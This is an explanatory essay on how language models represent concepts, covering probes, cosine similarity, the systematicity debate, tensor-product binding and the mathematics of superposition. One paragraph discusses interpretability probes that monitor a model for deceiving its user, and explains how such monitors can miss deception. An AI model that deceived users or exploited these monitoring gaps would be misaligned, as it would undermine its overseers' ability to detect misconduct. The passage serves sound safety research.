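# How AI systems represent concepts: fixed structure and context-dependent change

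## What it means for a neural network to represent a concept

A neural network is a computer program that turns one set of numbers into another through a long chain of simple arithmetic. A training procedure automatically adjusts millions or billions of multipliers in that arithmetic until the outputs are right. Language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word of a text. No one enters a definition of "river" or "debt", but the trained model can write competently about rivers and debts, so something in the arithmetic must stand for them.

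*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the field's aim as reverse engineering a network into algorithms and concepts that people can understand. Researchers find patterns of numbers inside networks, but they disagree about how orderly those patterns are. If each concept had one fixed pattern in every text, a researcher could compile a dictionary of patterns once and keep using it. If the network instead computes a new pattern for each context, a dictionary entry that is right for one text may be wrong for the next. Much of the disagreement is about what "orderly" means.

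*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across different contexts. Its meaning must stay the same across those contexts, but the numbers that represent it can change, and no human language needs to have a word for it. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) sets a low bar for having a concept, which requires no consciousness or mental states. On his account, a network captures which things are cats if its internal patterns distinguish cats from everything else. It captures part of the meaning of "cat" if it also represents relations, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur.

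### From a word to a list of numbers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that processes a text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token the model looks up a starting list of numbers, a vector, in a fixed table. "Bank" gets the same starting vector every time. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream, and usually credit Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, for the account of it. In nearly the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the step at layer $\ell$ is

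$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h$ is the vector at one position. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Context enters through attention, which, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out, reads the vectors at the current position and all earlier ones and writes its result into the current one. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one piece of input, so a single occurrence of "bank" has a different activation at every layer.

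In an invented model whose vectors hold only three numbers (real ones hold hundreds or thousands), "bank" might start out as (0.5, 0.5, 0.4). If "river" comes before it, attention brings in information from that word and the layer adds (0.4, −0.4, 0), giving (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). If "savings" comes before it, the layer adds (−0.4, 0.4, 0), giving (0.1, 0.9, 0.4).

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, traced the same process in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019. They used a short story in which "bank" occurs four times, twice in each sense, and split every activation into components that they had labelled by hand. At the lookup stage, all four activations for "bank" were identical. In the later layers, the activation for the bank where the character stops before a trip had components labelled "financial" and "investment", while the one for the "grassy bank" she sits on had components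 for water, places and sitting down. A human reader would take the fourth occurrence, in "then a bank of earth", as a riverbank, but its activation still contained finance components because GPT-2 computes each position only from the words up to that point, and "of earth" comes after "bank".

Older systems had no such step. Word2vec (2013) gave each word one vector for all its uses. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) describes such a vector, in a simplified picture, as roughly an average of the word's senses, weighted by how common each is. If three quarters of the uses of "bank" were financial, the invented model's average would be (0.3, 0.7, 0.4), which matches neither sense exactly.

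*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured how much a word's activations change with context in three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. On average, the best single fixed vector for a word explained less than 5% of the variation among that word's activations. This figure covers only the variation between occurrences of the same word, and two such occurrences were still more alike than two different words. The variation is also systematic. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) reports that in the sentence "She swims toward the bank", BERT's activation for "bank" was closer to those for "shore" and "beach" than to those for "treasury" and "ATM". In "She deposits it in the bank", the order reversed. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) describes a tool that plots 1,000 occurrences of a word, and the points generally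 form clusters by sense.

### Features, directions and distances

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, however the network encodes it. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out that influential papers use "feature" both for things in the world, such as a dog's snout, and for things in the network, such as a neuron. Philosophers call the first the content of a representation and the second its vehicle. It is clearest to use "feature" for the content and "representation" for the vehicle, which is a pattern of activation that carries information about something and that later computation can use.

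The simplest form a representation can take is a direction in activation space, a line along which one can read or change the strength of a feature. In the invented model, the second coordinate is such a direction, with a value of 0.1 for the river sense and 0.9 for the savings sense. The third coordinate is 0.4 for both and might encode something they share, such as the word being a noun. Directions in real models rarely line up with single coordinates, partly because models represent more features than they have dimensions (superposition).

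To find a direction, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. They collect many activations of "bank", label each by sense, and fit a rule that separates the labels, such as "savings if the second number is above 0.5". A probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label, so its score needs checking. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check, a control task with random labels. If a probe also does well on random labels, its score on the real ones is little evidence about the network.

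The other basic measurement is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. It equals the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For the two "banks", the products sum to 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.34, and each vector has length √0.98, so the similarity is 0.34/0.98, or about 0.35.

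This similarity score can be misleading. Raising the shared third coordinate from 0.4 to 4 in both vectors increases the similarity to 0.96, even though the second coordinate separates the senses as well as before. Something like this happens in real models, where a few dominant dimensions can give unrelated words high similarity scores.

Representational geometry is the set of distances and angles among the activations for a group of concepts. The values of one concept sometimes lie along a curve or surface, called a manifold. The usual example is the days of the week, which can lie on a circle so that Sunday is next to Monday. A straight line from Monday to Sunday would put those two days at opposite ends.

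### Three meanings of "structured"

People who say a network's concepts are structured may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, discusses ideas closely related to all three as ways a representation can be in a usable format.

In one sense, a neural network represents a concept if it uses the same numbers for that concept in every context. Baker and colleagues describe a related property, invariance. For example, an internal state for "there is a cat" stays the same whatever angle the cat is seen from.

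A representation can also consist of separable parts, which can vary independently and which the network can recombine. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example. If "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), then "dogs jump" is their sum, (2.6, 1.5), and one could substitute another animal without changing the verb's vector. (A sum alone loses word order, so it would be the same for "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs".) Separable parts do not guarantee that a network will handle new combinations. Baker and colleagues cite experiments by Montero and others in which better-separated representations did not necessarily improve performance on them.

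The last meaning is regular geometry, where distances among the representations mirror relations in the world. Philosophers call this an iconic format, and a map is an everyday example.

A representation is fluid when the code for the same word or concept changes with the context. The geometry of the codes can still be regular. In a second invented example, three towns lie along a road, with one mile between the first and second and two miles between the second and third. A network encodes them as (0, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0) in one context and as (2, 5), (2, 6) and (2, 8) in another. Every code has changed, but the distances between the points are 1, 2 and 3 both times, so both sets of points are accurate maps of the road. A probe trained in the first context to read mileage from the first coordinate would output 2 for every town in the second. Conversely, if the towns are given random numbers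 that never change, the code is stable but the distances between the numbers carry no information about the road.

The code for the word "bank" changes with context, but this is not clear evidence that concepts are fluid. The network might hold two concepts, riverbank and financial bank, each with a fixed code, and use context only to choose between them. That would fit the dictionary view, with two entries instead of one. It is harder to tell whether the code for a single sense also changes. In Liu and Han's story it did, at least somewhat. The two financial uses of "bank" had different mixtures of components, and the second included a component for following the word "a". A defender of stable codes can reply that the finance component was present both times and the rest of the vector was recording other things. One story in one small model does not settle the question.

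### Information that is present and information that is used

A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from a network, but not that the network uses it. Suppose the next layer of the invented model scores the word "deposit" as ten times the second coordinate of "bank", which gives 1 after "river" and 9 after "savings". The first coordinate separates the two senses equally well, so a probe that reads it would always be right. But the layer does not use the first coordinate, so changing it from 0.1 to 0.9 in the savings case leaves the score for "deposit" at 9.

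Whether information is decodable also depends on the decoder. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose output signals contain the identity of the object in view, although no simple readout can extract it until the brain has processed the signals further. Researchers mostly use linear probes, which can only weight and add coordinates, because they assume that the next layer can probably extract whatever a linear probe can. This is a reasonable guess about what the network *could* use.

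Brains and neural networks can carry information that they do not use. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give examples of both in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Researchers can decode the category of an object a person sees from activity in broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those areas predict how the person will categorise it. Language models can encode grammatical properties that their training task did not require, and a probe's accuracy in detecting a property does not necessarily show how much the property matters to the model's behaviour. To test whether a system uses the information, Hu and colleagues recommend removing or altering it and checking whether later computation changes as expected.

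Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied words like "bank" in three models of very different sizes. They first compared activations for the same word in two contexts. In GPT-2 Small, the average cosine distance (one minus the similarity) was 0.07 in the early layers, 0.22 in the middle and 0.17 in the late ones. The activations moved apart and then partly back together, and the larger models showed the same pattern. But the next-word predictions read off at each layer kept diverging to the end. The researchers then replaced the activation in one sentence with the activation from the other and let the model continue. After a swap in the early layers, about a third of the model's ten most likely next words matched those of the sentence the activation came from. The share was nearly four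 fifths in the middle layers and about 97% in the late ones.

The late figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model is about to read its prediction from the vector being replaced, so the prediction has to follow whatever the vector's geometry. The middle-layer result is better evidence that the model uses the swapped activation, since many later layers could still have overridden the swap. One printed pair is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". A model that reads from left to right must have identical activations at "bank" in both sentences, so swapping them there could change nothing. The large effects presumably come from pairs in which the clue comes before the ambiguous word. The experiment still gives reason not to assume that a small distance between two activations means a small difference in what the model will do.

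This matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its internals, for instance with a probe that raises an alarm when the model seems to be deceiving its user. The probe can miss deception because the model's way of representing it has changed since the probe was trained (some representations flip during a single conversation), or because the probe reads information that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety until someone has tested the probe in new contexts and checked that changing what it reads changes the model's behaviour.

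## Arguments for fixed structure and for context-dependent concepts

Philosophers and psychologists argued about whether concepts have fixed codes decades before anyone could measure a language model's activations. Most of the classic arguments start from one of two facts. People easily combine familiar ideas into new thoughts, which suggests that thoughts have reusable parts. They also understand the same word differently in different sentences, which suggests that the parts change with context.

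### The argument from systematicity

The best-known argument for reusable parts comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They argued against connectionism, the proposal that minds are networks of simple units joined by weighted connections. Today's neural networks descend from the connectionist models of the 1980s.

Fodor and Pylyshyn begin by observing that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They call this property systematicity, and they contrast it with learning a language from an enormous phrase book. Someone who works from a phrase book can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each entry is independent of the others.

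The next premise is that thought is systematic too. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn are "prepared to bet" that this also holds for animals without language. Otherwise, some animals could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger than the square.

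They then argue that this can't be an accident and that the only explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. For this explanation to work, the code for each part must also contribute roughly the same meaning in every context. Knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" does not help much with "the man kicked the bucket" when the phrase means that he died.

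The last premise is that connectionist networks lack such parts. In the models Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, activity in a unit labelled "A and B" might cause activity in a unit labelled "A", but the second unit is not part of the first. The link comes only from training, and different training could have produced a network with one of the two thoughts and not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that adding units for "John as the one who loves" and "John as the one who is loved" would not help, because these units are no more closely related to each other than either is to a unit for "has a handle". If a designer gives the network real parts, they say, the result is a conventional symbol-processing machine running on network hardware. In their view, psychologists would then learn something about how the brain implements thought, but nothing new about thought itself.

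This is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on the absence of good rival explanations. Some critics also denied that thought is systematic. McLaughlin (2009) reports their objection in *Systematicity redux* and then defends the claim. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected to the premise about networks because connectionists had already made many attempts to build structured representations.

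Systematic behaviour in language models has another possible explanation, one that was much less obvious in 1988. Almost every common noun appears both before and after verbs in ordinary text, so training penalises a model that can handle only one order. This could produce systematic behaviour whether or not the model's activations have reusable parts. A large enough phrase book with entries for both orders would pass the same test. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument gives a reason to look for reusable parts in a network that behaves systematically, but researchers still have to check whether the network has them.

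Fodor and Pylyshyn also anticipated the objection that word meanings shift with context. They suspected that people overestimate how much this happens. "Chicken" means an animal in "feed the chicken" and a food in "chicken to eat". If the words "feed the" could create an animal meaning, then "feed the veal" should be about feeding a calf. It isn't, so they concluded that "chicken" already has two meanings and the context only selects one. A good book is good to read and a good rest leaves one refreshed, but they argued that "good" has a single meaning, with a blank that is filled by whatever interest people take in the thing. A defender of stable codes can therefore accept that what a word seems to mean varies a lot with context.

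### Binding by multiplication

A network that stores "dog", "cat" and "chases" also has to record who is chasing whom. This is the binding problem. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) sets out a general solution, which Smolensky began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. His method splits a structure into roles and fillers, represents each as a vector, multiplies each filler's vector by its role's vector, and adds the products.

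Suppose the agent role (the one who chases) is (1, 0) and the patient role (the one being chased) is (0, 1). Let "dog" be (1, 1) and "cat" be (1, −1). The verb is the same in both sentences, so this example leaves it out. Plain addition gives (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0) whichever animal is chasing, so it loses the word order, as with "dogs chase cats" earlier.

The tensor product of a filler and a role is a grid that contains every number in the filler multiplied by every number in the role. With fillers written as columns and roles as rows, "dog chases cat" is

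$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

and "cat chases dog" is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The two grids differ. To find out who is chasing, one multiplies each row of the grid by the agent role, number by number, and adds up the products in each row. This gives (1, 1), or "dog", for the first grid and (1, −1), or "cat", for the second.

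The recovery is exact here because the two roles are at right angles. If the patient role were (0.6, 0.8) instead, it would overlap with the agent role, and the same multiplication on "dog chases cat" would return (1.6, 0.4), which is "dog" plus 0.6 of "cat". Smolensky proved that exact recovery is still possible as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, but it requires multiplying by a different vector. In this example (1, −0.75) works, since multiplying it by the agent role gives 1 and by the patient role gives 0. The drawback of the grid is its size, because the number of entries is the filler length times the role length, and nesting one structure inside another multiplies that number again.

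So a network can, in principle, have parts that vary separately and keep track of how they are arranged. Smolensky did not accept that this made networks merely hardware for symbol processing. He expected a network that only implemented a symbolic system to be just as brittle as that system. He thought the symbolic description of a sentence was often useful, but that the processing should satisfy many soft constraints in parallel and follow symbolic rules only approximately.

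Fodor and McLaughlin replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990) that the parts in a tensor product are not real parts. Anyone who writes down "John loves the girl" has also written down "John", and a machine can react to that word. A tensor product needn't contain its fillers in this way. The example above hides the problem, because its simple roles leave "dog" sitting in the first column of the grid. With the agent role set to (0.6, 0.8) and the patient role to (−0.8, 0.6), which are still at right angles, "dog chases cat" becomes

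$$\begin{pmatrix}-0.2&1.4\\1.4&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

Neither column of the matrix is the vector for "dog" or "cat". Multiplying the matrix by the agent role still gives exactly (1, 1), the vector for "dog", but Fodor and McLaughlin would say that "dog" was absent until someone computed it, and that an absent part can't cause anything.

A defender of tensor products can answer that this multiplication is just a weighted sum, which network layers routinely compute. If a later layer computes it, the recoverable "dog" affects what happens next even though no column contains it. A researcher could test this in a given network by changing the grid so that multiplying by the agent role gives "cat" instead, without changing the patient. If the network's answer to "who is chasing?" changed to match, it would be hard to deny that the agent's code had a causal role. Whether the parts are literally present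 would then be a matter of format, with no effect on behaviour.

Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that nothing forces a network with tensor products to be systematic, since a designer could build one that represents "dog chases cat" but not "cat chases dog." This is true, but a programmer could also write a symbolic program that accepts only one of the two sentences. In both cases, systematicity follows only if some further rule makes every filler available for every role. Seven years later, Fodor's *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997) still argued against Smolensky's solution.

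A different objection concerns similarity. To compare two bound pairs, one multiplies the similarity of the fillers by the similarity of the roles:

$$(f_1\otimes r_1)\cdot(f_2\otimes r_2)=(f_1\cdot f_2)(r_1\cdot r_2)$$

In the example, "dog" and "cat" are at right angles, so "dog as agent" and "cat as agent" have a similarity of zero, although both are agents. "Dog as agent" and "dog as patient" also have a similarity of zero, although both are dogs. Martin and Doumas (2019) argue in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems* that binding by multiplication therefore cannot explain human thought. People judge a fuzzy cactus and a fuzzy penguin to be somewhat alike because both are fuzzy, but the tensor products for the two are about as dissimilar as "cactus" and "penguin" alone. Choosing vectors that overlap would restore some similarity, but overlap between roles causes the mixing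 shown earlier.

The construction proves that binding is possible in a network, but it doesn't show that trained networks use tensor products. Researchers have since looked for the binding mechanisms that language models learn. The construction also shows how comparing activations can mislead. A researcher who compared only the activations for "dog as agent" and "dog as patient" would find no similarity and might conclude that the network had two unrelated codes, even though it used the same vector for "dog" both times.

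### Coffee in a cup, a can and a tree

Smolensky also supplied one of the main examples for context-dependent concepts. In *The Constituent Structure of Mental States* (1987), another reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, he asked how a network would represent coffee. One way to find out is to subtract the pattern for "cup without coffee" from the pattern for "cup with coffee". What remains includes features for a hot brown liquid, a burnt smell and curved sides that touch porcelain. The same subtraction with a can gives something more like loose grounds, and with a tree it gives beans on a branch. On this account, coffee is represented by a family of similar vectors, each carrying some of its context, rather than by a single vector.

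An invented example helps show what this does and does not establish. Suppose five coordinates record whether something contains caffeine, is brown, is liquid, is granular and grows on a branch. Coffee from the cup is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), from the can (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) and from the tree (1, 0, 0, 0, 1). The cosine similarity is 0.67 between cup and can and 0.41 between cup and tree, so the code for coffee changes with the context. But the caffeine coordinate is 1 in all three vectors. Someone who thinks concepts have stable codes would say that this coordinate is the concept and the rest is information about the particular coffee. Without it, the cup and tree vectors would share nothing, and they would have to say instead that "coffee" has several meanings, as "chicken" does.

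The result depends on which properties are listed, and Smolensky, too, wrote his list by hand to make a point. In a trained network, nobody chooses the list. Smolensky notes in *Proper treatment of connectionism* that even training doesn't specify what values the units between input and output should have. The subtraction is still a good experiment to run on a trained network, and the coffee example is most useful as a description of that experiment. The example doesn't show how much the results would have in common, or whether later layers would use the common part.

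Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that if coffee in a cup and coffee in a can are represented by different constituents, then the ability to think about one does not explain the ability to think about the other, which leaves systematicity unexplained. Context-dependent parts can explain recombination only if something about them carries over from one context to another. This seems right, but what carries over needn't be an identical vector. It could be a rule for producing the appropriate coffee vector for each container, including containers the network had never seen with coffee in them.

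### Copycat and the cost of hand-built descriptions

A different case for fluid concepts came from research on analogy. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy*, criticised programs that found analogies between descriptions their designers had already prepared. One such program matched the solar system with the atom, but its input listed only a few relevant facts, arranged so that the correspondence was easy to find. In their view, writing the descriptions had required most of the intelligence. They argued that people choose how to describe a situation while looking for the analogy, and that the two processes affect each other.

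Their alternative was Copycat, a program by Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell that solves puzzles about strings of letters. In one puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the task is to change xyz in the same way. A natural description of the first change is "replace the rightmost letter with its successor". This rule fails for xyz because z has no successor in Copycat's alphabet, which does not wrap around to a.

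The failure raises Copycat's temperature, a number that controls how random its choices are, so the program tries more unlikely alternatives. By now the z in xyz has activated the concept "last letter of the alphabet". This is linked to "first letter of the alphabet", which describes the a in abc, so the program may pair a with z. Once it treats "first" and "last" as counterparts, it can more easily swap other opposites, such as right with left and successor with predecessor. The rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter with its predecessor", and the answer is wyz. Many people find this answer elegant, but the program more often produces duller ones such as xyd.

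In this puzzle, what counted as "the same" change depended on the context, and a fixed description written in advance would have missed it. That supports Chalmers and his colleagues' claim about analogy. It gives weaker support to the idea that concepts themselves have no fixed form, because Hofstadter and Mitchell gave Copycat a permanent stock of concepts, including "successor", "predecessor" and "opposite", and connected them by hand. During a run, the program changes how active each concept is and how easily one can stand in for another. A program can apparently use a completely fixed set of concepts very flexibly.

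The complaint about hand-built descriptions also applies less to language models, since nobody writes their activations by hand. A transformer revises each vector layer by layer, which at least resembles the mixing of perception and reasoning that Chalmers and his colleagues wanted. As with the two senses of "bank", we can't tell from the design alone whether this revision changes a concept's code or only selects a fixed one.

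### Concepts made for the occasion

The most radical position denies that there are any stable concepts. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou used the term "ad hoc categories" for categories that people put together for a particular goal, such as things to save from a burning house. Athanasopoulos and colleagues describe how later researchers extended this idea to concepts in general. In *Ad hoc cognition*, Casasanto and Lupyan (2011) suggest that the apparent stability of concepts may be an illusion, and that people construct every concept, category and word meaning afresh, and never identically, each time they use it.

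Some evidence shows that supposedly settled ways of thinking can change quickly. Dutch speakers call musical notes high or low, while Farsi speakers call them thin or thick. In *The Thickness of Musical Pitch* (2013), Dolscheid, Shayan, Majid and Casasanto had people sing back notes while they looked at lines on a screen. The height of the lines affected the pitch that Dutch speakers sang, and the thickness of the lines affected the pitch that Farsi speakers sang. After brief practice in describing notes as thin or thick, Dutch speakers showed the thickness effect too. This is good evidence that language does not fix concepts permanently. People may still have a stored concept of pitch, though, which the practice added to or reweighted.

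Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, distinguishes the information a person stores about a category from the representation the person uses in a particular thought. Each occasion activates only a small part of the stored information, depending on the context, so the representation can vary a great deal while the stored information stays largely the same. This distinction removes part of the disagreement.

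In a language model, the trained weights are a fairly close analogue of the store, and the activations are an analogue of the representation in use. Almost any change to the earlier text alters the activations slightly, so the strict claim that no representation is ever the same twice is nearly trivial for a transformer. A more interesting claim would be that the changes are large, leave no shared component, and affect the model's later computation. Casasanto and Lupyan's argument about people doesn't establish this for any network.

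### Systematic behaviour in trained networks

By the 2010s researchers could examine Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge by training a network on some combinations and testing it on others. Many networks did badly on the new combinations. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) showed that a small transformer could do much better if its training rewarded it for generalising.

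The experiment used an invented language in which words stand for coloured circles or for operations on them. A participant might see that "dax" means a red circle, "zup" means a yellow one, and "dax fep" means three red circles. "Zup fep" should then mean three yellow circles. Participants answered correctly about 80% of the time. Their mistakes had patterns, such as treating "fep" as the name of a single circle.

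The network trained on a long series of such puzzles, each with newly assigned meanings. Memorising that "dax" meant red didn't help, because "dax" might mean blue or "repeat three times" in the next puzzle. After this training, the network solved new puzzles about as accurately as people and made some of the same mistakes. A standard network with no built-in symbols can therefore learn to recombine new words systematically. But it failed completely on a test that required longer outputs than it had practised, and on some more complex sentence structures. A person who had understood the rules would probably have solved at least some of these harder problems.

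In this experiment, "dax" has to make the same contribution to every instruction within a puzzle, as Fodor and Pylyshyn required, but its meaning in each puzzle depends entirely on the examples given there. The network's behaviour was both systematic and context-dependent, so the two properties are compatible. However, the results were only about behaviour and did not establish whether the network used anything like a tensor product or kept a reusable code for "repeat three times".

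Later papers disagree. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Willig, Wüst and colleagues (2025) argue that networks trained this way succeed, if at all, only under a very narrow set-up, and that human-like systematicity is still missing. By contrast, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that ordinary networks could learn to handle new combinations of familiar task components. This happened when the networks and training data were large enough and the training examples covered the space of tasks well. In the networks that succeeded, a linear probe could read the separate components from the activations. Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted this kind of link between systematic behaviour and separable parts, though decoding the parts does not show that the network uses them.

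Large language models also fail in a way that looks like a violation of systematicity. Berglund and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B" and found that they generally could not answer questions that required "B is A". GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Yet models could make the reversal when the statement was in their prompt. Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed that whoever can *think* one thought can think its rearrangement, and a model that can read, restate and reason about both versions seems to meet that standard. In terms of Shea's distinction, the models failed to retrieve a fact stored in their weights in the other direction, but the representations they built from the prompt may have been systematic.

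## The mathematics of capacity and the trade-off between separation and generalization

Whether a network can recombine concepts depends partly on how many separate codes fit into one activation and how those codes are arranged. Mathematicians can work out some of this using geometry, without examining a trained network. The results limit what any network can do, but they don't show which arrangement training will produce.

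### How many directions fit into an activation

Two arrows in a plane can be perpendicular, but a third arrow can't be perpendicular to both. Likewise, a space with d dimensions can hold at most d directions that are all perpendicular to one another. If a language model reserved a perpendicular direction for each feature, an activation of 4,096 numbers could hold at most 4,096 features, far fewer than the number of things models can write about.

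Many more directions are available if they can overlap a little. A network uses superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) say there is ample evidence that networks do this. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives the standard argument for why so many nearly perpendicular directions can fit.

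One way to build random vectors of length 1 is to set each of their d coordinates to +1/√d or −1/√d by a coin flip. The overlap of two such vectors (their cosine similarity) is the number of coordinates on which they agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by d. When d = 4,096, these two numbers are nearly equal, so a typical overlap is about 1/64, or 0.016. For an overlap of 0.1, two vectors would have to agree on at least 2,253 coordinates, compared with an average of 2,048. The chance that a pair has an overlap larger than μ, in either direction, is at most 2exp(−dμ²/2), which is about 1 in 390 million for μ = 0.1.

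A set of m vectors contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The chance that at least one pair overlaps too much is no larger than the sum of the chances for the individual pairs, a rule known as the union bound:

$$P(\text{some overlap exceeds }\mu)\;\le\;\frac{m(m-1)}{2}\cdot 2e^{-d\mu^2/2}\;<\;m^2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$$

The right-hand side is at most 1 when m is no larger than exp(dμ²/4). Below that size, some sequence of coin flips must succeed, so a suitable set of vectors exists. For overlaps of at most 0.1, this guarantees about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions. Tripling the dimensions to 12,288, the width of the largest GPT-3 model from 2020, raises the guaranteed number to about 2 × 10¹³, almost 800 million times as many.

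The guaranteed number of directions depends heavily on the permitted overlap. With a limit of 0.05 and 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives only 13 directions, although 4,096 perpendicular ones exist, so it is a poor lower bound for small overlaps. For an upper bound, Garg and his co-authors use a 2003 theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon. It implies that, for a fixed small overlap, the number of directions can grow at most exponentially with the number of dimensions.

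### Why sparsity matters, and what linear reading costs

Overlaps cause trouble when several features are present at once. Suppose an activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength z. Probing for feature i along its own direction, $a_i$, then gives

$$\text{reading}_i = z_i+\sum_{j\ne i} z_j\,(a_i\cdot a_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference from other features. If at most k features are active, with strengths between −1 and 1, the interference is at most kμ. With four active features and overlaps of at most 0.1, a probe's output is at most 0.4 for an absent feature and at least 0.7 for a feature at full strength, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the two cases.

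With 100 active features, the same guarantee is useless because it allows an error of 10. But positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, so the typical error for the coin-flip vectors in 4,096 dimensions would be only about 0.16. If all 28,000 features were active at full strength, it would be about 2.6, well above the signal. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, which means that any one text must involve only a small fraction of the features the model can represent. This is plausible for language, since a paragraph about river fishing has nothing to do with most topics.

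Superposition fits the dictionary view of concepts, because each feature keeps the same direction in every text. But a probe's reading of a feature can change with the context, because other active features overlap with it. With overlaps of 0.1, a feature at strength 1 could read as 1.3 in a text that also activates three features with positive overlap, and as 0.7 in a text that activates three with negative overlap. Someone who looked only at the readings might conclude that the model represented the concept more weakly in the second text.

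To keep the total error below a fixed limit, the permitted overlap has to shrink as k, the number of features active at once, grows, and smaller overlaps need more dimensions. Garg and colleagues show that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough for m features. By the formula above, a million features with ten active at a time and an error below 0.5 would need about 22,000 dimensions. Increasing the million features to a trillion would only double that number, but increasing the ten active features to twenty would quadruple it. The number of dimensions needed therefore grows much more slowly with the total number of features than with the number active at once.

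They also prove that linear reading requires at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, so no linear scheme could do much better. Non-linear reading needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions. This result comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct sparse signals from few measurements.

Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0), "dog" (0, 1) and "fox" (0.6, 0.8), and only one of them is active at a time. When "fox" is active at strength 1, the activation is (0.6, 0.8), so a probe for "cat" along (1, 0) reads 0.6 even though "cat" is inactive. A non-linear method can instead choose the combination of concepts that produces (0.6, 0.8) with the smallest total strength. "Cat" at 0.6 plus "dog" at 0.8 has a total of 1.4, while "fox" alone has a total of 1, so the method correctly chooses "fox". It also identifies "cat" and "dog" correctly when either is active. No set of linear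 probes can read all three exactly, because three weighted sums of two numbers can't vary independently.

This affects what a network can use, because each neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum. The neuron then usually adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function, but Garg and colleagues prove that these steps hardly help. A function that only increases with its input can't reverse the order in which the weighted sum ranks two groups of activations. The same limit applies to standard sparse autoencoders, which read features in a single step of this kind. The proof leaves open whether several layers in a row could recover more.

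The result also shows that linear reading requires the *probe* for each feature to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features. The feature directions themselves do not need to be nearly perpendicular to each other, although superposition is often described that way. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which linear probes work even though all the feature directions are almost parallel, because each includes the same large vector. Similarly, the two senses of "bank" stayed separable when a large shared coordinate made them look alike. The picture of one direction per feature, with unrelated features at right angles, holds only if the directions and probes all have length close to 1 and the reading error is close to zero.

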